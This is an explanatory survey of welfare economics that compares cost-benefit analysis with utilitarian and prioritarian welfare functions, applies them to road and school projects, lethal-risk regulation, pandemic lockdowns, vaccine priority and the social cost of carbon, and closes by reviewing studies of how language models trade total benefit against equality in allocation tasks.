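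The school now ranks first. Taxing 20 thousand back from the richest raises only 13 thousand, while bringing the other two groups up to what the school would have given them costs about 17 thousand, so the road's larger money total is no longer enough to make everyone better off. This result depends on people keeping their benefits whatever they earn. If benefits vary with income, as in Hylland and Zeckhauser's model, an analyst also has to count the school's own effect on people's work, and Hylland and Zeckhauser's argument for the road applies again.

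These weights favour the poor much less than ordinary equity weights do. A pound for the poorest counts for less than two pounds for the richest, whereas under ordinary weights with η set to 1 it counts for sixteen. The weights measure the cost of redistribution, so officials who disagree about equality can use the same figures. But that cost depends on how strongly people respond to taxes, and a stronger response widens the gap between the weights on rich and poor. Hendren also accepts that a positive weighted total doesn't make a project desirable if some people lose and the government doesn't adjust taxes to compensate them.

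An adviser has better grounds for using the weights as prices than for treating them as the moral views of the society that chose the tax schedule. In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl inferred weights from American taxes between 1979 and 2010. They argue that the results either undermine the method's moral relevance or conflict with assumptions that economists routinely make about welfare.

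### Comparing what different policies deliver

The marginal value of public funds extends this approach from taxes to spending. It is the amount that recipients would pay for a policy divided by the policy's net cost to the government, after counting later changes in tax revenue and benefit payments. A cash payment that changed nobody's behaviour would score 1. If recipients value a policy and it eventually pays for itself, its score is infinite.

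For a tax cut, the score is 1 divided by Hendren's weight, or about 1.54 for high earners and 0.87 for recipients of the tax credit. So raising $1 from high earners leaves them about $1.54 worse off, and spending that dollar on the credit leaves low earners about $0.87 better off. The scores measure these losses and gains, but whether the exchange is worthwhile is a moral question.

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, calculated the score for 133 American policies from the past half-century.

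| Type of policy | Marginal value of public funds |
|---|---|
| Health and education of low-income children | Above 5 on average |
| Most policies for adults | 0.5 to 2 |
| Health insurance for adults | 0.40 to 1.63 |
| Housing vouchers, food stamps and similar help | 0.65 to 1.04 |
| Tax credits and cash welfare for poor households | Below 0 to 1.20 |
| Cuts in top tax rates | 1.16 to infinite |

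Four large expansions of children's health insurance eventually returned an average of $1.78 to the government for every $1 it first spent, because the children grew up to pay more tax and claim fewer benefits. Policies for adults more often reduced earnings. Many individual estimates are very uncertain. For example, the estimate for the 1981 cut in the top tax rate is infinite, but its confidence interval includes 1. Averages across groups of policies are more reliable.

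These results suggest that cash is often a more expensive way to help poor families than spending on their children. They are weaker evidence against Hylland and Zeckhauser, because a policy that pays for itself will usually pass an unweighted test too. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser say that their general findings would be very similar under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The harder cases are policies that help poor people at a net cost, such as food stamps. A government that cares enough about the recipients can still accept a low score for these policies.

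### Losers whom an income tax cannot find

Projects often affect people on the same income differently, but income tax treats them alike. Suppose the road's harm to the poorest group consists of noise and dirty air, and falls entirely on the half who live beside it. Each of them suffers harm equivalent to losing 4 thousand. Paying everyone in the group 2 thousand would match the average loss, but would leave the roadside residents 2 thousand short and give the others 2 thousand for no loss. Fully compensating the roadside residents through income tax would mean paying everyone in the group 4 thousand, at twice the cost.

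Hylland and Zeckhauser acknowledged this limit. When benefits vary within an income group, they would accept a smaller total benefit for a more even spread. But this doesn't always favour projects for the poor. Suppose two projects have equal total benefits and each reaches half the people at every income level, but one gives more to the rich and the other more to the poor. They would choose the one that favours the rich, who can better bear the risk of being left out, and use taxes to correct the difference between income groups.

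Some needs that a project affects, such as blindness, are easy to recognise, and a government can pay benefits for them directly. Others, such as a bad back made worse by a longer walk to work, don't appear in any tax record. Kaplow and Shavell admit that a few people might lose when taxes replace a redistributive legal rule, but see no reason to think courts would do better. That is plausible for accident law, where only people who end up in a lawsuit receive anything. Their argument is less convincing for a road, because planners can see from a map who lives beside it.

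*When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?* lists further exceptions from the theory of taxation, including tax evasion, tastes that vary with income and incentives that people don't notice. Theorists are still refining the conditions on tastes. In *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) study when a government that already has the best possible income tax should also use price controls or benefits in kind. They prove that it should leave goods markets alone if differences in people's tastes meet certain conditions.

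### Whether the tax change will happen

Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed that a government chooses its taxes and projects in a single decision, though they acknowledged that real politics does not work this way. They thought that if governments make the two choices separately, a group that wants more equality should pursue it in both. They also suspected that richer voters would accept housing subsidies for the poor more readily than cash grants. Zachary Liscow later found support for this in surveys and experiments. In *Redistribution For Realists* (2022), he argues that many people who resist redistribution through taxes are willing to support it in transport, food and housing.

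In the most detailed reply to such doubts, *Redistribution with Political Constraints*, Weisbach (2024) argues that taxes don't have to respond to each new law or project separately, as long as they respond to the combined effect on incomes. The American system has changed often and become markedly more progressive over several decades, which he considers strongly suggestive evidence that it does respond. But a national trend doesn't show that particular losers were compensated. Taxes and benefits can become more progressive overall while towns hit by Chinese imports recover only a fifth of their lost wages.

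Weisbach also argues against redistributing through legal rules even if taxes fail to adjust. If officials can bend rules to help the poor, their successors can bend them to help the rich. If one government moves $10 to the poor at a cost of $2, and the next moves it back at the same cost, the country has spent $4 and redistributed nothing. He adds that legislatures have staff and data for designing taxes, while courts have no similar resources for redistribution. These are good reasons for judges to be cautious, but they apply less to a finance ministry choosing between a road and a school, because the ministry already has the income data and often sets the taxes too.

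### Liscow's argument that efficient rules favour the rich

Liscow's *Is Efficiency Biased?* gives an example like that of the two levees. A city can build neighbourhood parks for $1 million each. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for one and residents of a poor neighbourhood $500,000, although a park would improve well-being equally in both. Only the rich neighbourhood's park passes the money test.

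Supporters of the tax-based approach have a strong answer if the city can tax the benefit. The city could charge the rich neighbourhood $2 million, spend $1 million on a park there and give the other $1 million to the poor neighbourhood in cash. The poor residents would prefer the cash to a park they value at $500,000. The rich residents would break even, which is better for them than paying $1 million for a park in the poor neighbourhood. Liscow objects that cities often build the rich neighbourhood's park but never give the poor neighbourhood the cash.

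Liscow calls a policy rich-biased if its benefits under the money test rise with people's incomes. Policies that provide parks, clean air or safer roads are usually rich-biased, because rich people will pay more for these things. A policy that only changes how much money people have is neutral, since rich and poor people alike would pay a dollar to get a dollar. For example, a factory's smoke costs two identical laundries the same profit whether their owners are rich or poor. Liscow thinks the effects of neutral policies may even out over time, but those of rich-biased policies will not. He would reject an efficient policy if it is rich-biased and its effects on distribution are likely to persist.

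Choi (2023) replies in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* that calling a policy biased makes little sense if the rich both benefit from it and pay for it. This holds for a park funded by a local levy, but not for one funded from general taxation. Liscow himself says it is an open question how often distributional effects persist.

The road in our example would pass his test because it only changes incomes, which makes it neutral by his definition. The test is useful for finding methods that repeatedly favour the rich, but an adviser also has to check whether a particular project harms the poor.

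### What an adviser needs to know about tax plans

Tax plans can change the ranking even if no money is lost in the transfers. The table shows the change in total well-being under four plans.

| Tax plan | Road | School |
|---|---|---|
| No change with either project | −0.105 | +0.231 |
| Richest pay the poorest 8 only if the road goes ahead | +0.542 | +0.231 |
| Richest pay the poorest 8 with either project | +0.542 | +0.816 |
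| With the road, taxes leave each group 1 better off than the school would | +0.360 | +0.231 |

If the government intends to give transfers to the poorest whichever project it builds, those transfers aren't a reason to prefer the road. An adviser who counts them only in the road's favor will recommend the wrong project. The adviser therefore needs to know what would happen to taxes under each option, and can't rely on a general promise to look after the losers.

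A transfer planned only alongside the road may also fail to pass. If none of the money would be lost in the transfer, the road has a higher expected total than the school when the chance of enactment is above about 52%. If half would be lost, the chance must be above 93%, and if three quarters would be lost, the school is better even if the transfer is certain to pass. Including the transfer in the same bill as the road might justify an estimate of 93%, but a minister's statement that the tax system can deal with inequality would not.

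The adviser should also ask when payments would start, how long they would last and which losers would qualify. A road can harm people for decades, and a later budget can abolish the tax credit meant to compensate them long before the harm ends. As Kaplow and Shavell point out, the officials who set taxes still need to know who gains and who loses.

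## How the choice of rule changes decisions about deaths, pandemics and climate

Taxes and transfers can compensate people who lose money, but not people who die, so an adviser has to weigh changes in the risk of death against money in the appraisal itself. The rules sometimes lead to opposite recommendations on policies that change this risk, and sometimes barely differ.

### The value of a statistical life

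Cost-benefit analysis needs a price for safety, which economists infer from what people give up to reduce their own risk of dying, for example by taking a safer job at lower pay. Suppose a worker would give up at most $1,000 a year in pay to lower their annual risk of death by one in a thousand. A thousand such workers would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death among them, so their value of a statistical life is $1 million. This figure only describes how they trade income against small risks, and doesn't imply that any of them would accept $1 million in exchange for certain death.

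*Assessing the Wellbeing Impacts of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Three Policy Types* (Adler, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) puts the typical American value of a statistical life at around $10 million. Figures for poorer countries are less settled. For a country with an average income of $10,000, the same brief suggests about $670,000, while the follow-up, *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a Pandemic* (Adler, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), suggests about $1.65 million.

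The value rises with income because a rich person gives up less well-being with each dollar. If analysts used each person's figure, a measure that protected rich people would pass more easily than one that gave poor people the same protection. Agencies avoid this by using one average for everyone, but they then value preventing a death at 85 the same as preventing one at 20. Some analysts therefore divide the average by average remaining life expectancy, which gives a little over $300,000 per year of life in the United States. They then multiply this figure by the years each age group stands to gain.

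### The social value of risk reduction

Adler replaces the value of a statistical life with the social value of risk reduction, which is the increase in social welfare per unit of reduction in one person's current risk of death. For a utilitarian, it equals the lifetime well-being that the person can expect if they survive the year, minus the lifetime well-being they will have had if they die now. A prioritarian applies the function g to each possible lifetime total before taking the difference. (This is the ex post version.)

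Suppose, for simplicity, that a year's well-being is the logarithm of income in thousands, and that everyone who survives this year lives to 80. Surviving would then give a 20-year-old 60 more years and a 60-year-old 20 more. If their incomes are the same, a utilitarian gives three times as much weight to protecting the younger person. A prioritarian who sets γ at 2 gives it nine times as much, because the younger person would otherwise die at only 20.

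Two 60-year-olds, one living on $10,000 a year and the other on $160,000, each stand to gain 20 years of life. A year brings the poorer person 2.30 units of well-being and the richer person 5.08, so a utilitarian counts the richer person's survival 2.2 times as much as the poorer person's. With γ = 1, a prioritarian counts the two equally, and with γ = 2, the poorer person's survival counts 2.2 times as much. The richer person's value of a statistical life is 35 times the poorer person's, because it also reflects that each dollar matters less to the richer person.

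Adler's simulation uses American death rates, adjusted for income, and 25 groups, one for each combination of five ages and five income levels. The table shows four of these groups. Each row is scaled so that the value for a 60-year-old on a low income is 1.

| | Age 20, low income | Age 20, top income | Age 60, low income | Age 60, top income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | 2.8 | 44.6 | 1 | 18.4 |
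| Utilitarian value | 2.8 | 5.7 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Prioritarian value, γ = 2 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 1 | 0.7 |

Many people will also dislike the utilitarian row, which still favours saving the rich because the model assumes that a year on a higher income contains more well-being. The size of the gap depends on the income at which a year counts as zero well-being. This zero point did not affect the utilitarian choice between the road, the school and the clinic, but it matters here because survival adds whole years. If a year on 5 thousand counted as zero, saving the person on 160 thousand would count five times as much as saving the person on 10 thousand, instead of 2.2 times.

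The prioritarian row reflects what philosophers call fair innings. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients, aged 20 and 70, who would each live ten more healthy years with it. A utilitarian is indifferent if those years would be equally good. A prioritarian gives the drug to the 20-year-old, who has had less life so far. Adler and his co-authors proved that both the ex ante and ex post versions of prioritarianism always give the young more relative weight than the utilitarian sum does. The prioritarian value also depends on people's past earnings, which an agency would need to know or assume.

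### How much a safety measure may cost

Adler also used each method to calculate the highest average cost per person that would be justified for a measure that lowers the average risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

| Who is protected | Who pays | Cost-benefit analysis | Utilitarian | Prioritarian, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | Equal amounts | $91 | $48 | $78 |
| Everyone equally | In proportion to income | $91 | $77 | $159 |
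| The youngest | Equal amounts | $132 | $71 | $178 |
| The youngest | In proportion to income | $132 | $108 | $360 |
| The poorest | Equal amounts | $15 | $32 | $98 |
| The poorest | In proportion to income | $15 | $51 | $201 |

Only the utilitarian rule rejects a measure that protects everyone equally and costs each person $60, and only cost-benefit analysis rejects one that protects just the poorest and costs each person $30.

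The $15 figure comes from using each person's own value of a statistical life. An agency that used the average for everyone would get $91 in every row, which is close to the prioritarian's $98 for protecting the poorest at equal cost. Using an average removes the bias against protecting poor people, but the agency would still approve the same total cost whether rich and poor paid equal amounts or in proportion to income.

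Adler's book *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* criticises cost-benefit analysis. According to Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), he argues that protection from lethal risks should not depend on what people can afford, and that society should care whether the poor or the rich bear the cost. He favours a prioritarian function for regulating such risks. His first criticism has less force against agencies that already use one average value for everyone, but the second applies to them fully.

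### Paying to stop a pandemic

The value of a statistical life applies to small risks, but COVID-19 posed a large risk to many people. Ferranna, Sevilla and Bloom (2021), in *Addressing the COVID-19 Pandemic*, cite Adler's calculation for a 1% risk of death. A value of just over $9 million implies that a person would pay about $90,000 to remove that risk, but Adler calculates that the person would pay about $46,000, because each further dollar is harder to give up.

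Ferranna, Sevilla and Bloom therefore worked out what people would pay from a model of lifetime well-being. They divided the US population into five income groups and two age groups, under 65 and 65 or over. Without intervention, 70% of people catch the virus and 0.67% die. Among older people, 4.96% of the poorest fifth die, compared with 1.62% of the richest fifth. The alternative is a year of strict control that prevents every death but shrinks the economy. The table shows the largest loss of GDP at which strict control is still worthwhile under each rule, when only people under 65 bear the loss.

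| Who bears the loss | Cost-benefit analysis | Utilitarian | Prioritarian, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the poor, relative to income | 36.8% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Everyone in proportion to income | 36.8% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| Mostly the rich, relative to income | 36.8% | 40.9% | 40.0% |

If control cost 30% of GDP, it would pass a cost-benefit analysis in all three cases, but a utilitarian or a prioritarian would support it only if the rich bore most of the loss. At 39%, it would fail a cost-benefit analysis even if the rich bore most of the loss, but a utilitarian or a prioritarian would still support it in that case.

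Cost-benefit analysis gives a high limit in the first two rows because rich people would pay so much to remove the risk. An older person in the richest fifth would give up about $119,000, and one in the poorest fifth about $6,200, even though the poorer person is three times as likely to die. If the same number of deaths fell evenly across income groups, the cost-benefit limit would rise to 44.7%, because more of the people saved would be rich. The same change would raise the utilitarian limit only from 15.3% to 16.1% when the poor bear most of the loss.

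When the poor pay, more concern for the worse off lowers the limit, because the worst off include people who die young of causes other than COVID-19. These people lose income under strict control and gain nothing from it, and they outnumber those who die young of COVID-19.

In the model, an uncontrolled virus does no economic damage. In reality, frightened people stay at home even without controls, so control costs less relative to doing nothing than the model implies, and every limit should be higher. Even the lowest limit in the table is well above the 4.4% by which the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to shrink in 2020. For losses of that size, strict control is better than doing nothing under all three rules.

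### Choosing between lockdowns

Governments also had to decide what kind of control to use and when to start. The 2020 brief by Adler and colleagues compares suppression (a single lockdown that lasts until the virus almost disappears) with repeated shorter lockdowns that begin whenever deaths pass a threshold. Starting either policy very late is almost the same as letting the virus spread.

When the analysts valued each life at 150 times GDP per person, cost-benefit analysis favoured early suppression. When they valued each year of life at three times GDP per person, a late start also became acceptable, because most victims were old and lost fewer years. When they lowered that value to GDP per person, a very late start was best for both policies. All three results come from unweighted cost-benefit analysis, so the monetary value placed on life changed the recommendation even though the rule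 stayed the same.

The brief then applies a welfare function that gives substantial priority to the worse off. A late start was best for the repeated lockdowns when the poor bore a disproportionate share of the cost. When the rich bore more of it, a very late start was no longer best for repeated lockdowns, and early suppression did better than late suppression.

Adler and colleagues found much more agreement between the rules in their 2023 follow-up. They modelled eight age groups and lockdowns that cut people's contacts by 50% to 90%, starting when COVID-19 patients filled either 30% or 70% of intensive care capacity. The tightest lockdowns that started at the 30% threshold came out best. Cost-benefit analysis ranked the options much as a welfare function with inequality aversion of 2 did. Raising inequality aversion to 10 hardly changed the ranking, although a gain then counts about a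 thousand times as much for someone half as well off.

The main reason is that the tightest lockdowns were shorter, so they reduced both deaths and economic losses compared with a moderate policy. Every age and income group did better on average. The choice of rule could matter more in the move from a lenient policy to a moderate one, because that move hurt many younger and poorer groups and helped the others.

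A rule that considered only the very worst off gave a different answer. In the model, these are the youngest of those who die at the end of the first year whatever the government does. Lockdowns make them worse off without lengthening their lives, so the later trigger was better for them when lockdowns were moderately tight. The agreement between the other rules also depends on the virus. With one that spread faster and killed a smaller share of those infected, as Omicron did, the case for the earlier trigger was less clear, especially when the rule gave high priority to the worse off.

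These results are compatible with the large differences in the earlier table. Ferranna, Sevilla and Bloom examined how much control was worth, while the follow-up compared forms of control to find the best one. The follow-up also accounted for older people having spent much of their lives in poorer times, which put more of them among the worse off and strengthened the prioritarian case for protecting them.

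### Who gets the first vaccine

When vaccine doses are scarce, the rules can differ sharply on who should get them first, even if everyone agrees on the medical facts. Given the death rates in Ferranna and colleagues' pandemic model and a fully effective vaccine, cost-benefit analysis assigns the first dose to an older person in the richest fifth, who would pay the most for it.

A utilitarian gives the vaccine to an older person in the second-poorest fifth. It lowers that person's risk of death by 3.51 percentage points, compared with 4.96 for an older person in the poorest fifth. But each point is worth 1.48 times as much for the slightly richer person, because they can expect a longer and better life. Their 3.51-point reduction is therefore worth as much as a 5.2-point reduction for the poorer person, which is slightly more than 4.96.

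A prioritarian also vaccinates poor older people first but may vaccinate poor younger people before rich older ones. An agency that used the same value of a statistical life for everyone would start with older people in the poorest fifth, since they face the greatest risk. These comparisons leave out any effect of vaccination on transmission, which could justify starting with people who have many contacts.

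### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to decide how much a cut in emissions is worth. The US Environmental Protection Agency averages three models to get an estimate of $190 a tonne without equity weights. *Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon* (Prest, Rennels and colleagues, 2024) reports that the weights in the 2023 version of Circular A-4 raise the figure nearly eightfold in one of those models, whose unweighted estimate is close to the average. That implies roughly $1,500 a tonne.

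The increase is so large because most of the harm falls on people outside the United States who have lower incomes than the median American. At η = 1.4, someone with a tenth of the median American's income gets a weight of about 25. The increase therefore depends on counting harm to people in other countries. A measure that cut emissions for $50 a tonne would pass with or without the weights, but one that cost $500 a tonne would pass only with them.

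The $1,500 is measured in dollars to a median-income American, so an analyst has to weight the costs of cutting emissions the same way. If people with twice the median income pay, each dollar of cost should count as about 38 cents. If the reference were someone with a tenth of the median income, the same harm would come to about $60. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol found in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change* that estimates can differ a hundredfold depending on which region supplies the reference income, so a headline figure is almost meaningless without its reference income.

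The size of the increase also depends on the method of weighting. A higher η gives more weight to poor people today, but it also raises the discount rate on benefits to future people. Anthoff and Johannes Emmerling separated these two effects, and their central estimate is that equity weighting raises the social cost of carbon about 2.5-fold from an American perspective, much less than eightfold.

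### From a standard appraisal to a welfare function

Few agencies have the data or time to model everyone's lifetime well-being. Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson, in *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, offer a simpler method, intended partly for low- and middle-income countries, that starts from an ordinary appraisal:

1. Divide the monetary benefits and costs between groups that differ in income, age or health.
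2. If the appraisal used one average value of a statistical life, replace it with values that vary by income and age.
3. Multiply each group's benefits and costs by a utilitarian weight.
4. Repeat the calculation with prioritarian weights.
5. Give policymakers the results under several sets of weights.

The second step is necessary, even though it brings back the higher values for rich people that agencies took care to remove. In Adler's figures for 60-year-olds, the value of a statistical life is 18.4 times as high at the top income as at the low one. The top income is about eight times the low one, so with logarithmic well-being an extra dollar adds about an eighth as much to the richer person's well-being. Dividing 18.4 by 8 gives 2.3, the utilitarian value in the earlier table. If an analyst instead applied the weights to the average value, which already contains an equity weight, the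 poorer person's safety would count eight times as much as the richer person's.

Analysts can calculate the weights in advance, since they do not depend on the policy. Information about who bears the costs is often the hardest to get, and appraisals have rarely examined it. The method also assumes that everyone has the same preferences, and its weights, like all fixed weights, are less accurate for very large changes, such as a year-long lockdown.

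### When the rule matters most

The choice of rule matters most when one income group gains and another loses, and when richer people would pay much more than poorer people for what is at stake, such as safety. The choice also affects how much should be spent in total and who should receive scarce goods, such as the first vaccines. It matters much less when nearly all groups gain from the same option, as they did from the tightest lockdowns.

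The choice of rule also matters less when a government can change who pays. Suppose strict control of a pandemic would cost 30% of GDP. If the poor lost the largest share of their income, the policy would pass a cost-benefit test but not a utilitarian one. Shifting the loss towards the rich, for instance through unemployment benefits funded by taxes on high incomes, would make the two rules agree.

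## How language models weigh total benefit against equality

Researchers have tested which rule language models apply when they aren't given one by having them divide work, goods and money. Some conclude that models choose the largest total even when the result is severely unequal, while others conclude that models avoid inequality more than people do. Much of this disagreement comes from the tests. Equal division lowers the total in only some of them, and some models fail to find the division that satisfies the rule they are applying.

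### Sharing work among twelve recipients

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign tasks to 12 smaller language models of very different ability. The tasks were maths problems and factual questions, arranged in 63 sequences of 50. For each task, the allocating model picked a recipient, saw the result, and passed the task to another recipient if the first one failed. Each task stood for a job opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counted as better off.

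The score is (1 − Gini) × return. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the recipients' task counts are, from 0 when all get the same number to nearly 1 when one recipient gets every task. The return is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. The table compares three of the models with simple rules that don't use a language model.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
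|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Efficiency rule: those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian leaning, and kept that conclusion in the version published in July 2026. All 20 models spread the tasks less equally than random choice did, but none came close to maximising the return. The highest return, from Hunyuan-TurboS, was little more than half of what the efficiency rule achieved.

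Using the fairness rule for 55% of the sequences and the efficiency rule for the rest would give an average equality of 0.640 and an average return of 76.4, both higher than any of the 20 models achieved. Each model could therefore have improved on both measures, regardless of how much weight it gave to each. This makes the results much stronger evidence that the models allocate poorly than that they follow any particular welfare function.

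Each model received a rating of every recipient's general ability at the start. Shi and colleagues found that several of the best-known models kept relying on these ratings after outcomes had contradicted them, which is one reason for the poor results. The models also received only the three most recent rounds of history, while the efficiency rule used each recipient's whole record.

The return measures how efficiently the group produces correct answers, so "utilitarian" is also a doubtful name for it. If each task does its recipient the same amount of good, total well-being is the same whoever gets the task. An allocator who cares about the return is more like an employer who wants productive staff than a government that wants its citizens to live well.

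Small changes to the instructions shifted the balance. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation, its equality figure fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return rose. Threatening penalties for high inequality raised equality by an average of 0.08 across ten models and lowered the return by 6.3.

### Dividing goods that people value differently

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models for the fairest way to divide goods, using problems from an earlier study of human participants. In one problem, three people, here called Ann, Bob and Cara, share three items and 5 units of money. The table shows what each item is worth to each person.

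| | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Bob | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Cara | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Ann gets the first item, Bob the second item and the money, and Cara the third item, each has 45, for a total of 135. The highest possible total is 140, but it requires giving Cara both the first and third items, which leaves Ann with at most the 5 units of money. The equal division was proposed by 55% of the human respondents. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did.

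Two of the models that seemed indifferent to inequality often chose the equal division when they only had to pick from a list. GPT-4o chose it more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it.

Judging by the models' explanations, this may be because they often gave out items one at a time to whoever valued each most, which tends to produce a high total and rarely an equal division. They also made mistakes when comparing values. Even when Hosseini and Khanna told the models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o found the most equal division only about 17% of the time and the others hardly ever did. For GPT-4o and Claude, at least, the difficulty seems to be largely in finding an equal division.

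*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) reports a much larger test of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, typically with five people and 15 items. The researchers asked the models for a fair allocation without defining "fair". They compared each allocation's total value with the highest possible total. To measure envy, they compared how much each person valued their own bundle with how much they valued anyone else's after one item was removed from the other person's bundle. A score of 100% on the envy measure means that nobody would prefer another person's bundle without the item they most wanted from it.

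| Allocator | Share of the highest possible total | Envy score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Maximising the product of people's values | 86% | 100% |

The last row shows maximum Nash welfare, a standard algorithm that maximizes the product of utilities. It ranks divisions the same way as a prioritarian function with γ = 1, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The models could have removed nearly all the remaining envy by giving up another 6 to 8 points of the total.

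In these invented problems, some people's values for the goods added up to more than twice other people's. Maximising the total then gives most of the goods to whoever reports the largest numbers, much as it favours the person in Sen's example who takes great pleasure in everything. As the gap between people's totals grew, the models' divisions produced more envy but kept the total high. The models did better on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, where everyone has the same 1,000 points to distribute. Equal points can't fully explain this, because the models also did better on the Spliddit problems than on invented problems with equal totals.

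Cookson and colleagues told the models to reply with only the allocation, without reasoning, which favours easy methods such as giving each item to the person with the highest number. But inability to solve the problem doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers presented the envy condition as a pure maths problem, with no people and no mention of fairness, GPT-4o and Gemini stopped doing worse as the totals diverged. Asking them to be fair had apparently led them to put some weight on the total as well. Claude favoured the total in both versions.

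### Splitting a pot of money

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ten models whose weights anyone can download. Their main test was a version of the dictator game in which one player decides how much of a pot to offer another. If the second player refuses, the first keeps everything, so a selfish player has no reason to offer anything. Most of the models offered close to half.

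To measure this, Cook and colleagues used a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If the player offers a share p of the pot, up to half, the result is worth

(1 − p) − α(1 − 2p)

to that player. The first part is what the player keeps. The second subtracts a penalty for having more than the other player, and α sets its size. Raising the offer by one percentage point costs the player one point and narrows the gap by two. Keeping everything is therefore best if α is below 0.5, and an equal split is best if it is above 0.5.

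Cook and colleagues' estimates of α lie between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the models, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 in experiments with people. Llama 4 Maverick's was about 0.2, and Gemma 3 offered nothing so often that they could not estimate its α. The offers show that α is above 0.5 for most of the models, but its exact size is much less certain because a higher α combined with more randomness in the answers would produce the same pattern of offers. This game alone therefore cannot show how much stronger a model's aversion to inequality is than a person's.

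The game also provides little evidence about how much total benefit a model would give up for equality, because the pot is the same size however the player divides it. A utilitarian who thinks money is worth less to richer people would also divide it equally. The game tests whether the player will give up some of its own share. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) makes a related point about games in which sharing does change the total. In an earlier study of Yale law students, 78% put more weight on their own income than on the other person's, so some of their apparent preference for efficiency was self-interest. Having an uninvolved spectator divide money between two other people avoids this problem and is closer to a policy adviser's position.

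Cook and colleagues did test the models as advisers. The table shows their estimates of the average offer when the model advised the first player and when it was the first player.

| Model | Advising the player | Playing, described in the third person | Playing, described in the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
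| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first three models advised the player to keep nearly everything, but offered much more when they were the player. Their advice makes sense for someone hired to represent one side. A government's adviser has to consider both sides, so these figures don't predict what the models would recommend to a minister. They do show that the same model can go from recommending almost no sharing to offering an equal split when its role changes from adviser to player.

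Changing the story had a similar effect. When Cook and colleagues presented the game as a currency trade in which a trader could offer a buyer a discount, both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. The arithmetic was the same, but the change may be a sensible response to the setting, since few people think a trader owes a buyer half the value of a deal. The models' reasoning also included references to published research on such games, so some of their generosity may reflect what they had learned about how people usually play.

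### Searching for a model's degree of inequality aversion

A more direct approach is to assume that a model follows one rule from a known family and ask questions until only a narrow range of rules remains. The usual family is the power means. For n people with equal weight and levels x₁ to xₙ, the power mean is

((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low levels count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity only the lowest level counts. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 it approaches the nth root of the product of the levels. When the levels measure well-being, the family includes the utilitarian sum, maximin and, between them, the Atkinson functions, where p = 1 − γ. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) describes such functions as widely used in computer science.

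The ranking of the road, the school and the clinic changes with p. Here are the power means of the three groups' incomes, in thousands, after each project.

| p | Road | School | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 70.3 |
| 0 | 38.6 | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| −1 | 19.3 | 22.2 | 26.3 |
| Minus infinity | 8 | 9 | 12 |

An adviser with p = 1 picks the road, one with p = 0 picks the school, and one with p = −1 picks the clinic. A single choice between two projects therefore rules out some values of p.

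*AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) uses a search to find the value of p that fits a model's choices. It uses harms instead of benefits, so p ranges from 1, where only the average harm matters, to infinity, where only the largest harm matters. Suppose a disaster has hit two towns of equal size. One relief plan leaves each town with a harm of 10, and another leaves one with 4 and the other with 14. The second plan has the lower average, but the first is better if p is above about 1.74. If the model picks the second plan, the search continues below 1.74 with a new pair of plans that divides the remaining range. The search took ten questions or fewer on average, and never more than 25.

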